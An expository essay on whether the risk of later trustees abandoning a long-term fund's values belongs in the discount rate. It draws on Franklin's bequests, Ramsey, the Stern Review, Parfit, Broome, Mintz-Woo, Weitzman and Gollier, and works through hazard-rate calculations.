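# Choosing a discount rate when the risk of losing one's values grows over time

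## Discount rates, hazard rates and the loss of values

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a planner lowers the weight of a future benefit. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how high it should be for benefits generations away, and many philosophers hold that time alone is no reason to discount at all. But a plan can also fail because the people who inherit it stop sharing its purpose, or because they lose the money to someone who never shared that purpose. If the risk of such a failure is a reason to discount, the right rate depends on how large the risk is and whether it grows over time.

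Benjamin Franklin took this risk deliberately. In his will he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for trusts that were to last 200 years. According to HistoryNet, the cities were to lend the money at 5% a year to married men under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship and wanted to start a business. Franklin died in April 1790. Two centuries later the Boston trust held about $4.5 million, according to Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*. Philadelphia's held about $2 million, of which the city could spend $520,000. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* recounts that the city first decided to spend its share on promoting tourism. After a public outcry, a panel recommended educating young people in trades and applied sciences, which was closer to Franklin's wishes.

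A donor who founds a similar fund today has to compare what the money could do now with a benefit in the 2220s, when the trustees may want something else.

### The weight of a distant benefit

The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a benefit at a given date receives today. At a constant discount rate r, the factor for a benefit t years away is exp(−rt), which for small rates is almost the same as taking r off the weight every year. Small differences in the rate become enormous over long periods:

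| Discount rate | Weight after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1% a year | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 3% a year | 0.05 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 11 trillion |

A "near-zero" rate here means a discount rate on wellbeing of about 0.1% a year or less. At 0.1%, a benefit 1,000 years away has to be a little under three times as large as a present one to count equally. At 3%, it has to be 11 trillion times as large, so no realistic benefit that far away could affect a decision. For the 200-year fund, the weights are 0.82 at 0.1%, 0.14 at 1% and 0.002 at 3%.

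The words "on wellbeing" matter, because a rate on money is a different thing. The standard formula that connects the two carries the name of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, meaning goods and money. The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit is discounted only because it comes later. In the second term, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of one more unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%.

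The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives the formula from what an extra unit of consumption at date t is worth today, which is exp(−δt) times marginal utility at that date. The exponential factor shrinks at the rate δ. Marginal utility shrinks at the rate ηg, because consumption grows by g a year and each 1% increase in consumption lowers marginal utility by η%. The product shrinks at the sum of these rates, so the discount rate is δ + ηg.

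With δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate on money is 2.1%, nearly all of it due to growth. If growth turned negative, the rate on money could fall below zero, a possibility that Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, raise for unmanaged climate change. The growth term, though, reflects only the fact that a given sum does less for rich people than for poor ones. It has no bearing on how much a unit of wellbeing counts at a later date. Only δ settles that, and a risk of losing one's values, if it belongs in the formula at all, belongs in δ. (Official rates, which governments mostly apply to money, are therefore a poor guide to δ.)

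### Why Ramsey rejected pure time preference

Ramsey himself wanted δ to be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), on how much of its income a nation should save, he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and said it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", but he did not argue the point further. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that, from a universal point of view, when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Chichilnisky and colleagues make the same point with two lives identical except for their starting dates. At a pure time preference of 2%, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for half as much as one that begins today, and they find no serious ethical argument for treating people so differently by date of birth.

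Ramsey had sounded less strict in a 1925 talk to a private Cambridge society, where he remarked that the present value of the far future, at compound interest, is "almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers whether Ramsey changed his mind or merely adopted a more formal tone for a journal. Dasgupta then endorses a third reading, by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that the talk expressed a personal rate and the paper a rate for public decisions.

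Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* disputes this conclusion. It defends some preference for nearer wellbeing, partly because the ties that create special duties weaken over the generations and partly because later people will probably be better off. Many economists object to the sacrifice a very low δ would require of people today. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's simple model, with a 5% return on investment and η at 1, the optimal saving rate is 40% of output when δ is 3% and 98% when δ is 0.1%. The model has one good and no technical progress, so the 98% figure illustrates how large the sacrifice can be and is not a policy recommendation.

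Such a sacrifice makes sense only if later generations use the savings as intended, and Ramsey assumed that they would. He assumed that the community would always have the same motives for saving, so that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had put aside, and that no misfortune would destroy the savings. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, the economist John Maynard Keynes had suggested to him that future wellbeing should count for less in proportion to the chance that it never materialises. Ramsey neither accepted the suggestion nor argued against it. He conceded that wars and earthquakes, which destroy the principal as well as the interest, were his most serious omission.

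The same assumption supports his choice of a constant rate where the paper does allow discounting. Suppose that people in 1928 discount the next fifty years heavily and everything after that lightly. They will compare enjoyments in 2000 with enjoyments in 2050 using the low rate, while people alive in 2000 will use the high one. Ramsey ruled this out because it contradicts his hypothesis that successive generations share one system of preferences. His theory therefore doesn't cover a founder whose successors have different preferences.

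### The Stern Review and the chance of extinction

Sidgwick had allowed one exception to equal treatment, for the greater uncertainty about how present actions will affect later people and whether those people will exist. The Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change led by the British economist Nicholas Stern, based its rate on that exception. It set δ at 0.1% a year, solely to account for an assumed background risk of human extinction.

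A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years, and a less than one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts the first figure as reasonably plausible but rejects the other two as much too low, mainly because nobody knows that the yearly risk is constant. The risk of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist, but the risk from a new technology may come with a single transition and fade if humanity survives it.

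Stern later gave the practice a fuller ethical defence with Chichilnisky and Hammond. They start from a familiar test of fairness, in which someone chooses a policy without knowing which member of society they will be, with an equal chance of being each one. This is impossible with endless possible generations, because infinitely many equal chances cannot add up to one. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern therefore give each person an equal chance conditional on their generation arriving before extinction. The chooser then weights each generation's wellbeing by the probability that the generation will exist. The weights fall over time, as they would under pure time preference, but no one counts for less because of when they were born. The method works only if survival chances fall fast enough, relative to population growth, for the expected number of people who will ever live to be finite.

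### Hazard rates and survival

Two terms make this precise. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a loss happens, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that the loss has not happened by date t. A plan that lasts t years has to get through each year in turn, so S(t) is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ), where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. For small hazards the product is very close to

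S(t) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ))

The chance of surviving to a given date depends only on the sum of the hazards up to then. If the hazard is 0.1% a year for one century and 1% a year for the next, they add up to 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, and the chance of lasting both centuries is exp(−1.1), or 33%.

If the hazard stays at h every year, the sum is ht and S(t) = exp(−ht). A benefit B that arrives at date t only if the loss has not happened by then is worth B × exp(−ht) in expectation. A planner who is certain that the benefit will arrive but has a pure time preference of h gives it the same value. A planner who faces the hazard and one who has the time preference therefore agree about every benefit at every date and make the same choices, although the first discounts because of a belief about the world and the second because of a view about what matters. If the hazard varies, the hazard in each year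 acts as the discount rate for that year.

Separate risks add up in the same way if they are independent. If a founder puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year and the risk of the fund losing its purpose at 0.9%, the total hazard is 1% a year. The chance that the fund does its work in 200 years is then 14%, compared with 82% if extinction were the only risk. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how easily a risk to values could outweigh the risk of extinction in the discount rate.

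### Ways of losing one's values

Value compromise is any event or process after which resources or institutions no longer serve the values they were meant to. Its several forms differ from extinction in different ways.

Value drift is a gradual change in what people, institutions or AI systems want. Franklin's trusts may be an example. Their managers loosened the restrictions step by step, and Mental Floss reports that more than 7,000 medical students received loans from the Boston fund between 1960 and 1990. Whether this was drift depends on how one describes Franklin's purpose. The apprenticeships he knew had died out, and a trustee who cared about starting young people in a useful occupation could have approved all of those loans. Extinction is not open to interpretation in this way. It also happens at a particular time, whereas drift has no obvious date, so anyone estimating a hazard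 rate for drift must first decide how much change counts as a loss. Drift also leaves people alive, and they may live well by their own standards.

Capture occurs when a person or faction takes control of an institution and uses it for other ends, often leaving its name and assets in place. Philadelphia soon put its Franklin trust under a political committee, while Boston's stayed in private hands for much longer. BenefitsPRO (2017) reports that Philadelphia's fund reached 18% of the sum Franklin had projected for 1890 and Boston's reached 57%. The gap is consistent with politicians misusing the money, but bad luck or bad borrowers could also have produced it. Unlike extinction, capture can be undone. A legitimate owner's bad decision can be undone too, as when public protest stopped the tourism plan. But a captor can also use the resources against the founder's aims, which the founder would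 consider worse than having no fund.

Expropriation is the loss of the resources themselves through seizure, theft or confiscation. The trustees may still be loyal but have nothing left to spend. However, the wealth usually still exists, and whoever holds it may do some good with it.

In manipulation, an outsider uses deception or pressure to change the trustees' beliefs or wishes until they willingly spend the money on the outsider's aims. It can be the hardest form to notice, since the trustees may sincerely believe that they are following the charter. Unlike the risk of an asteroid strike, the risk of manipulation depends on the plan, because a larger fund is a more attractive target for manipulators, as it is for thieves.

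That dependence limits how far the Stern Review's method applies here. Chichilnisky and colleagues apply extinction discounting to a background hazard that human action barely affects. Beard and Kaczmarek likewise hold that a risk created by the choice being evaluated should be counted as a cost of that choice, not as a discount. But a founder can select trustees, write the charter and spread the money over several countries, so part of the hazard results from the founder's own choices.

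The weight on a future benefit also depends on how much value remains after the loss. Let v be the worth of the later outcome after value compromise, as a share of what the founder intended. The weight of a benefit at date t is then S(t) + (1 − S(t))v. For extinction, v is zero and the weight is just the survival probability. With a hazard of 1% a year and v at one half, the weight after 500 years is about 0.50, compared with 0.007 for the same hazard of extinction. If the successors do harm by the founder's standards, v is negative and the weight can drop below zero. A constant hazard of value compromise is therefore equivalent to a constant discount rate only when v is zero.

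The Stern Review's 0.1% rate covers none of these risks because it reflects only the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. The founder of a 200-year fund still faces two open questions. The first is whether the risk of value compromise should lower the weight of later benefits or be included in the forecast of what will happen, as some philosophers say of all such risks. The second is whether the rate can stay near zero when technology changes fast, if faster change raises the yearly chance of losing the values behind the plan.

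## Whether a risk of losing one's values belongs in the discount rate

A founder who fears that later trustees will abandon a fund's purpose might mean that a compromise in 2200 would be less bad than the same compromise in 2050, which is a form of pure time preference. The founder might instead mean, without any pure time preference, that a benefit planned for 2200 is less likely to arrive than one planned for 2050, because the trustees have 150 more years in which to change course.

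### Less important or less likely

Anyone who rejects pure time preference has to reject the claim about badness, because the date alone cannot make one of two equally harmful compromises matter less. A compromise in 2050 may still be worse than one in 2200, since it can also spoil the years between, but then it matters more because it does more harm, not because it comes earlier. Someone who rejects pure time preference can still accept the claim about likelihood. With a hazard of 1% a year from 2026, a fund has a 79% chance of still serving its purpose in 2050 and an 18% chance in 2200, and a founder can accept both figures while caring just as much about the people of 2200.

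Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, uses deaths from escaped radiation to distinguish how much a harm matters from how likely it is. At a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for as much as nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit puts the number at more than a billion, which is too high.) Parfit calls that valuation indefensible for deaths that actually occur. Someone might reasonably expect, though, that within four centuries people will invent a countermeasure or a medical remedy, making a leak much less likely to kill. Parfit accepts that this expectation, if plausible, would justify less concern about a distant leak. But he objects to expressing it as a discount rate, because that treats remote deaths as less important when they are only less likely.

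Parfit's greater objection is that a fixed discount rate also gives the wrong numbers, because predictions do not become less reliable at a fixed percentage a year, and some become more reliable. For example, it is safer to predict that some generation of trustees will have reinterpreted the charter by 2200 than by 2050. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Tyler Cowen, who had earlier written with Parfit against the social discount rate, adds that the risk may hardly grow with time beyond some forecasting horizon. Suppose the hazard of value compromise is 1% a year for a century and then disappears. The chance that the values survive falls to 37% and stays there. A planner who kept applying a 1% rate would undervalue a benefit 500 years away by a factor of 55, and one 1,000 years away by a factor of about 8,000.

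A change of values could still affect importance if a founder owes more to people who share the founder's ideals. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they depend on the agent's own ties. Parfit considered a discount for weakening kinship but argued that it should level off after some generations and not apply to grave harms. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, finds neither argument convincing and suggests that moral philosophers agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected agent-relative reasons. Even if that is right, shared ideals are a poor basis for a yearly rate, because a founder may have more in common with a sympathetic stranger in 2200 than with a hostile neighbour today.

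### A list of scenarios or a single rate

The philosopher John Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, starts from the possible results of each decision. The planner values each result separately, then combines the values in a way that accounts for the uncertainty. Broome allows that uncertainty can act as a discount factor, but only "in some special cases".

The usual way to combine the values of the possible outcomes is to multiply each by its probability and add them up, which gives the expected utility. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, points out that the option with the highest expected utility may not be likely to produce the best result. A 200-year fund with a 14% chance of keeping its purpose will probably fail, but it is still the better choice if success would do more than about seven times as much good as spending the money now.

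Kian Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, agrees that a full list of scenarios would be ideal but defends a discount rate as a simpler way to reach the same answer. This requires that the event come from outside the planner's model and that, once it has happened, the outcome have the same value whichever policy the planner chose. The proof compares two policies by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. Outcomes that follow the event have the same probability and value under both policies, so their terms cancel. Only the outcomes in which the policies differ remain, and their total probability is the chance that the event has not happened.

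The main attraction of including an event's probability in the discount rate is that nobody has to say how good or bad the event is. Some ethical theories give human extinction a value of zero and others leave it undefined, but the comparison between two climate policies is the same either way. The event doesn't have to be bad, and Mintz-Woo's sample estimate for climate policy includes a 1% chance that humanity will have left Earth by 2100, which adds 0.01% a year to the rate. The estimate adds another 0.01% for the chance that people stay on Earth but live in conditions that climate policy does not affect, such as sealed habitats. With the Stern Review's 0.1% for extinction, the total is 0.12% a year.

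Mintz-Woo calls these figures tentative. The paper also gives a range for extinction risk of 0.05% to 0.42% a year, meant to match a 5% to 50% chance of extinction by 2100. The upper end is too low, because a 50% chance over the 81 years from 2019 to 2100 requires a hazard of about 0.86% a year.

The estimate contains no term for changed values. *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons* (Minz Woo, 2013), an earlier paper by the same philosopher, comes closer by discounting for uncertainty about "radical societal reconstruction". A society that has rebuilt itself may have no use for what an earlier one left it. If the hazard of value compromise were 0.9% a year, as in the illustration above, it would be more than seven times the entire 0.12%, so a founder needs to know whether that hazard meets the conditions.

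Broome has a further objection to pure time preference. If the value of wellbeing depends on the date from which one looks at it, a government can rightly adopt a policy in 2020 while knowing that in 2023 it will rightly judge the policy to have been wrong. A discount for survival probability does not cause this problem, even if the hazard changes over time. A founder in 2026 who compares benefits in 2150 and 2200 uses the ratio S(2200)/S(2150), the chance that a fund still intact in 2150 will be intact in 2200. Trustees who find the fund intact in 2100 will divide both survival probabilities by S(2100), which leaves the ratio unchanged. They have reason to change the plan only if they learn something new about the later hazards.

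In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Christian Tarsney (2017) would include a risk in the discount rate if it is roughly constant and policy cannot affect it, but he finds very few such risks. Even the threat from asteroids, the most common example, depends partly on economic and technological progress, which policy influences. Nearby supernovae meet both conditions, but they are so unlikely that they justify at most a negligible rate.

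Tarsney also shows that a discount rate can keep applying after the reason for it has gone. Suppose a planner cares less about people who are not yet alive and uses a discount rate to approximate this. Within 90 or 100 years, new people will have replaced nearly everyone now living, but the rate will keep reducing the weight of later benefits. The same problem arises for a founder whose main worry is the handover from trustees they chose to trustees they never met. Most of the danger may be over in fifty years, but a constant rate would still be discounting for it in the year 2500.

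Mintz-Woo's method has a related weakness because it relies on probabilities that may be reasonable for the next 50 to 100 years but don't have much support beyond that. Mintz-Woo extends the same rate to later dates only tentatively, and those dates make up at least half of a 200-year fund's life.

### Four conditions

A short calculation gives the conditions for any risk. Suppose that a founder is comparing plans A and B. Let d be the amount by which A is better than B at date t if the founder's values have survived, and let d′ be the corresponding amount if they have not. The expected advantage of A is

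S(t) × d + (1 − S(t)) × d′

The survival probability does the work of a discount factor only if the second term is zero.

That happens when the loss is total, meaning the choice between A and B makes no difference afterwards, even though the world may still go well. If someone else eradicates malaria, a fund for malaria treatment has nothing left to contribute, although everyone is better off. The share v in the formula for partial losses therefore has to measure what the plan still contributes after the loss, not how well people live.

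The loss must also be permanent. If trustees can restore a fund to its purpose, the chance that it is serving that purpose at date t is higher than S(t).

The risk also belongs in the discount rate only if the choice between options doesn't change it. If option A survives with probability S_A and then yields a, while option B survives with probability S_B and then yields b, the difference in their expected value is S_A × a − S_B × b. In general, no single weight on a − b gives the right answer.

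Finally, the risk must apply to all the options. Even when neither of two plans changes the risk, only one may depend on people keeping their values. A fund that will vaccinate children in 2200 needs trustees who are still committed to its purpose then, but buried nuclear waste can poison people in 2200 whatever anyone believes. A government that discounted both for the risk of losing its values would undercount the harm from the waste, even if it estimated that risk perfectly.

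Value compromise is often neither total nor permanent. Franklin's Boston fund still did some good by lending to medical students, while a captor who works against the founder's aims makes d′ negative. Compromise can also be reversed, as when Philadelphia dropped its tourism plan after the protests. Permanence is more plausible under lock-in, when values or institutions stop changing for a very long time. Partial and reversible losses need separate formulas.

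Whether the choice affects the risk depends largely on who is choosing. A founder with £1,000 can do almost nothing about the values of an entire society in 2200 and can reasonably treat that risk as given, but has a good deal of control over who the first trustees are. A large government influences both society's values and the choice of trustees. Two similar funds under the same trustees share the same risk, but a fund and a gift spent this year do not. Using a rate therefore makes sense only in a fairly narrow case, where a small founder is choosing between similar long-term funds and fears a permanent, society-wide change that would leave the money useless.

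Putting the risk in the discount rate also requires that the size of the benefit not depend on whatever drives the risk. Suppose that technological change over the next two centuries is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the fund has a 10% chance of keeping its purpose and would produce a benefit of 10 units if it did. If it is slow, the chance is 90% and the benefit is 1 unit. The expected benefit is half of 1.0 plus half of 0.9, or 0.95. A planner who multiplied the average chance of survival, 50%, by the average benefit, 5.5 units, would get 2.75, nearly three times the correct figure. Mintz-Woo's requirement that the event come from outside the model excludes this case, since any serious forecast of the benefit would include the pace of technology.

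### Counting a risk twice and missing a remedy

Suppose that a fund would do 100 units of good in 200 years if its trustees remained loyal, and that the hazard of value compromise is 1% a year. The expected benefit is then 13.5 units. If an adviser's forecast already uses this figure, and the founder's accountant applies a 1% discount rate to cover the same risk, the result falls to 1.8 units, as if the hazard were 2% a year.

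In practice, double counting can be harder to spot. An adviser might base the forecast on the average results of past charitable trusts, including those that went astray, without mentioning value compromise. The forecast would then already include that risk, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice. Tarsney makes the same criticism of an argument for discounting in climate policy. Analysts already include uncertainty about a policy's effects among its costs and benefits, so the same uncertainty cannot also justify a discount rate.

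A fixed rate causes the opposite error when the plan lowers the risk. Suppose the founder can spend a tenth of the money on independent auditors and on courts with power to enforce the charter, and that this halves the hazard to 0.5% a year. The fund would then do 90 units of good in year 200 instead of 100. At a fixed rate of 1%, the safeguards reduce the present value from 13.5 to 12.2 units, so the founder rejects them. But with the safeguards the chance of survival is 37%, so the expected benefit is 33 units, more than double the 13.5 expected without them.

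In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, Ng (2016) would discount future welfare only for the chance that it is never realised, and would also count the effect of spending on the probability of extinction. Ng compares this to clearing a firebreak, which people become more willing to do as the danger grows. A fund at risk of losing its values also has more reason to spend on protection as the risk grows, but only up to a point. Over 200 years, halving the annual risk adds most to the chance that the fund's values survive when the risk starts at about 0.7%, where it raises that chance from 25% to 50%. If the risk starts at 5%, halving it still leaves a chance of less than 1%.

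Broome's list of scenarios avoids both mistakes, because each possible history appears once, with its own probability under each plan, but it takes more work. Mintz-Woo's shortcut avoids that work for extinction, where it is fairly clear that climate policy makes no difference afterwards. For value compromise, the founder has to do much of the work anyway, because finding out whether the shortcut applies means examining what would happen after the loss.

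### When a change of values is an improvement

So far every departure from the founder's values has counted as a loss. Franklin's will limited the loans to married men. If later managers of such a fund lent to women as well, they would depart from its terms, but many people would think they understood its purpose better than Franklin did.

Much depends on how the change comes about. Trustees may be wrong about the facts, for example if they close a good programme because of a faulty evaluation. An outsider may manipulate them, using methods that would work just as well if the conclusion were false. Or they may learn morally, changing their minds because of experience or argument that bears on whether the new view is right, such as hearing from the people an old rule excluded. One test is whether the founder would have agreed, given the same information and time to think. This is hard to apply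 to someone who died in 1790, and a skilled manipulator will have a persuasive account of what the founder would have concluded.

Agreement with the founder may also be the wrong standard. If there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone believes, a founder who wants the fund to do good, and not merely to follow instructions, has a reason to welcome any change that brings the trustees closer to those truths, even one the founder would have resisted for life. Such a change could lead the fund to do more good than the founder planned.

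Whether values change for better or worse can greatly alter the discount rate. Suppose there is an even chance that the trustees' values will have changed by 2200. If every change were a total loss, a benefit in 2200 would have a weight of 0.5, equivalent to a rate of 0.4% a year. Now suppose that moral learning multiplies the benefit's value by 1.5 and corruption multiplies it by 0.2. If learning accounts for half of the changes, the weight is 0.925 and the rate is about 0.045%. If learning accounts for more than about 62%, the weight rises above 1 and the rate becomes negative. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why setting the rate requires a view about the direction of change as well as its probability.

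Even if moral truths exist, it does not follow that later trustees are likely to find them. To expect this, a founder would need some reason to think that trustees will reason better than people do now, or know more of what matters. New technology might help them do so, but it might equally help people who want to mislead them. Still, a founder who believes in moral truths has a reason to avoid a charter that prevents all change, because it would preserve the founder's own mistakes.

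If there are no objective moral truths, later values can be better or worse only by somebody's standards. One founder may want trustees to revise a fund's aims after careful reflection, and would not see such a revision as a loss. Another may want the fund only to make loans to apprentices, and would count the same revision as a loss. The two could agree about everything that will happen over 200 years and still assign different hazard rates, without either being mistaken.

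### Comparisons that hold at any rate

Some long-term choices do not depend on the discount rate. Suppose a permanent compromise is possible during the next decade, and two equally expensive measures would lower its probability, the first by two percentage points and the second by one. Let V be the discounted value of everything that a compromise would destroy. The measures are worth 0.02V and 0.01V, so the first is twice as valuable for any positive V. The rate does matter when the alternative is to spend the money on people who need help now, because a higher rate reduces V but not the present benefit.

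Two plans can sometimes be ranked without settling the discount rate, even if their benefits arrive at different times. If plan A's running total of benefits is at least as high as plan B's at every date, A is at least as good at any discount rate of zero or more. A complete and permanent loss of values that threatens both plans equally would stop both totals in the same year, and A would have done at least as much good by then, whichever year it was.

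Suppose A delivers 10 units in 2050 and 10 in 2150, while B delivers 5 and then 14. A's cumulative total is higher at both dates, by 10 to 5 and then by 20 to 19, so the founder can choose A without estimating any hazard. If B delivered 16 units in 2150 instead, it would finish ahead by 21 to 20, and the choice would depend on the discount rate. B would be better below about 0.18% a year, and A above it.

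## How the discount rate behaves when the risk rises

Economists learned to discount for a changing risk by studying the risk of death. In the standard treatment, Yaari's (1965) *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, a consumer who does not know how long they will live multiplies the utility of consumption at each future date by the probability of being alive then. The same method can apply to other losses. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Dasgupta and Maskin, describes a blackbird that waits beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen, while a flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. The bird should discount the berries at the hazard rate of the crows' arrival. A founder faces much the same problem, with value compromise as the risk.

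### One more year and the whole period

A changing hazard produces two different discount rates. The rate for one further year at date t is that year's hazard, h(t). *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) shows that this rate becomes δ + h(t) if the planner also has a pure time preference δ. The average rate from today to date t is the mean of all the hazards up to t. The two rates are equal when the hazard is constant, but when it rises, the rate for one more year is always above the average because the average includes the safer early years.

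Suppose that the hazard is 0.1% a year now and grows by 2% a year, so that it doubles about every 35 years. Both figures are only illustrative, and economic models that derive the risk from technology can give other paths. The hazards up to date t then add up to

0.05 × (exp(0.02t) − 1)

where 0.05 is the starting hazard divided by its growth rate. The discount factor is the exponential of minus this sum.

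| Year | Hazard in that year | Average rate from today | Weight if the hazard rises | Weight if it stays at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27% | 0.17% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.74% | 0.32% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 0.64% | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 40% | 6.7% | 2 in a billion | 0.74 |

A founder comparing a benefit today with one in year 200 should use the average rate over the 200 years, 1.3%, which gives the later benefit a weight of about 0.07. Trustees in year 200 deciding whether to wait another year should use that year's rate, 5.5%. If the founder applied 5.5% to all 200 years, the weight would be about 0.00002, while today's rate of 0.1% would give 0.82.

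The rising hazard makes little difference for the first fifty years, which is one reason a planner might overlook it. The chance that the values survive falls to 50% in year 135, compared with year 693 if the hazard had stayed constant. The growth rate matters more here than the starting level. Halving the starting hazard to 0.05% delays the 50% point to year 168, while halving the growth rate to 1% delays it to year 207.

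Human mortality follows the same pattern. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825 that an adult's risk of death grows exponentially with age. With the figures in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky 2011), a 65-year-old has a yearly hazard of about 0.8%, which doubles every six or seven years, and a 5% chance of reaching 100. The hazard for the fund in the example grows about a fifth as fast.

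Barro and Friedman (1977) show in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* that if insurers sell annuities and life insurance at fair prices, an uncertain lifetime gives a consumer no reason to spend earlier. The risk of death reduces the weight of later consumption, but it also reduces the expected cost of that consumption by the same proportion, since the consumer pays for it only if still alive.

A group of charitable funds could in principle copy an annuity by agreeing that any fund that abandons its purpose must forfeit its assets to the others. Someone would have to rule that a fund had abandoned its purpose, though, and the scheme would fail if a change in the whole society's values left no loyal fund to collect the money, which may be the case that worries a founder most.

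### When the hazard is unknown

A founder doesn't know the true hazard, and averaging the possible rates is the wrong way to handle that uncertainty. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that a planner should average discount factors instead.

Suppose the hazard is constant but equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year. The chance of surviving 500 years is 61% at the lower hazard and 0.7% at the higher one, so the correct weight for a benefit in year 500 is the average of the two, 0.31. Discounting at the average hazard of 0.55% would give it a weight of only 0.06. The effective discount rate, meaning the rate at which the correct weight falls each year, starts at 0.55% and drops to 0.36% at year 100 and 0.11% at year 500.

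Weitzman's formula explains why the effective rate falls. At each date, the effective rate is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor at that date. Higher rates have discount factors that shrink faster, so they lose weight over time and the effective rate approaches the lowest rate that has any probability. When the rates are hazards, survival is also evidence about which hazard applies. A fund that is still intact after 500 years has a 99% probability of having faced the lower hazard all along, so the lower hazard is the right one to use for year 501.

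Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used the same idea to explain why people and animals seem to discount near delays more steeply than distant ones. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the derivation. Let the unknown hazard be λ, and suppose that its probability density is exponential with mean k, which is (1/k) × exp(−λ/k). Small hazards are then more likely than large ones, but no hazard is impossible. To find the discount factor at date t, one multiplies exp(−λt) by this density and integrates over all values of λ:

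∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This weight, 1/(1 + kt), is the hyperbolic discount function, which psychologists had already found to fit many experiments. The effective rate for one more year is k/(1 + kt). If k is 1%, the rate is 1% at first, 0.5% after a century and 0.1% after 900 years. A benefit 1,000 years away then has a weight of 0.09, whereas it would have a weight of 0.00005 if the hazard were known to be 1%. A founder who is unsure about a constant hazard therefore arrives at a near-zero rate only when choosing between benefits many centuries away.

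### Gollier's opposite result

Weitzman was writing about the return on capital, where a very similar argument gives the opposite answer. Suppose capital is equally likely to earn 1% or 5% a year for ever, and a project would pay £1 million in 200 years. That sum is worth £135,000 today at 1% and £45 at 5%. The average is about £68,000, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1.35%.

The French economist Christian Gollier instead calculated how much money invested today would grow. In 200 years £1 grows to £7.39 at 1% and to about £22,000 at 5%, for an average of about £11,000. An investment of £91 today would therefore produce £1 million on average, so the project is worth only £91 and the discount rate is 4.65%. As the period lengthens, Weitzman's rate falls towards the lowest possible return, while Gollier's rises towards the highest.

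Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They explain that both calculations ignore how much an extra pound is worth to the people who have it. If capital earns 5% for 200 years, people at the end will be extremely rich and an extra pound will mean very little to them. So each method has to adjust the probabilities for the value of an extra pound in each case, measured today for Weitzman's method and in 200 years for Gollier's. If people in each case save optimally, they are indifferent between £1 today and the sum it would grow into, and the two adjusted averages agree.

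This is easiest to see in the example with logarithmic utility, where η is 1. People then consume the same amount today whichever return they expect, so Weitzman's average needs no adjustment. In Gollier's average, the adjustment cuts the weight on the 5% case to only about 1 in 3,000. With the adjusted weights, £1 grows to £14.77, which again values the project at about £68,000. Gollier and Weitzman conclude that the common rate falls over time to the lowest possible one, as long as the uncertainty about returns is permanent.

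This problem does not arise for a hazard. Under the rules of probability, the chance that a founder's values survive for 200 years is the average of the chances under each possible hazard. Gollier's procedure would average the inverses of those chances, and the result would not be the probability of anything. The founder can therefore average survival probabilities without assuming anything about capital or saving, as long as the size of the benefit does not depend on which hazard is correct.

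### Even odds on a constant and a rising hazard

Now suppose the founder thinks that the hazard is equally likely to stay at 0.1% or to start there and grow by 2% a year. Averaging the two survival probabilities gives these results:

| Year | Chance that the hazard is constant, if values are intact | Effective rate for one more year | Weight of a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10% | 1.00 |
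| 100 | 55% | 0.38% | 0.82 |
| 165 | 76% | 0.73% | 0.56 |
| 200 | 92% | 0.51% | 0.44 |
| 250 | 99.9% | 0.11% | 0.39 |
| 300 | almost 100% | 0.10% | 0.37 |

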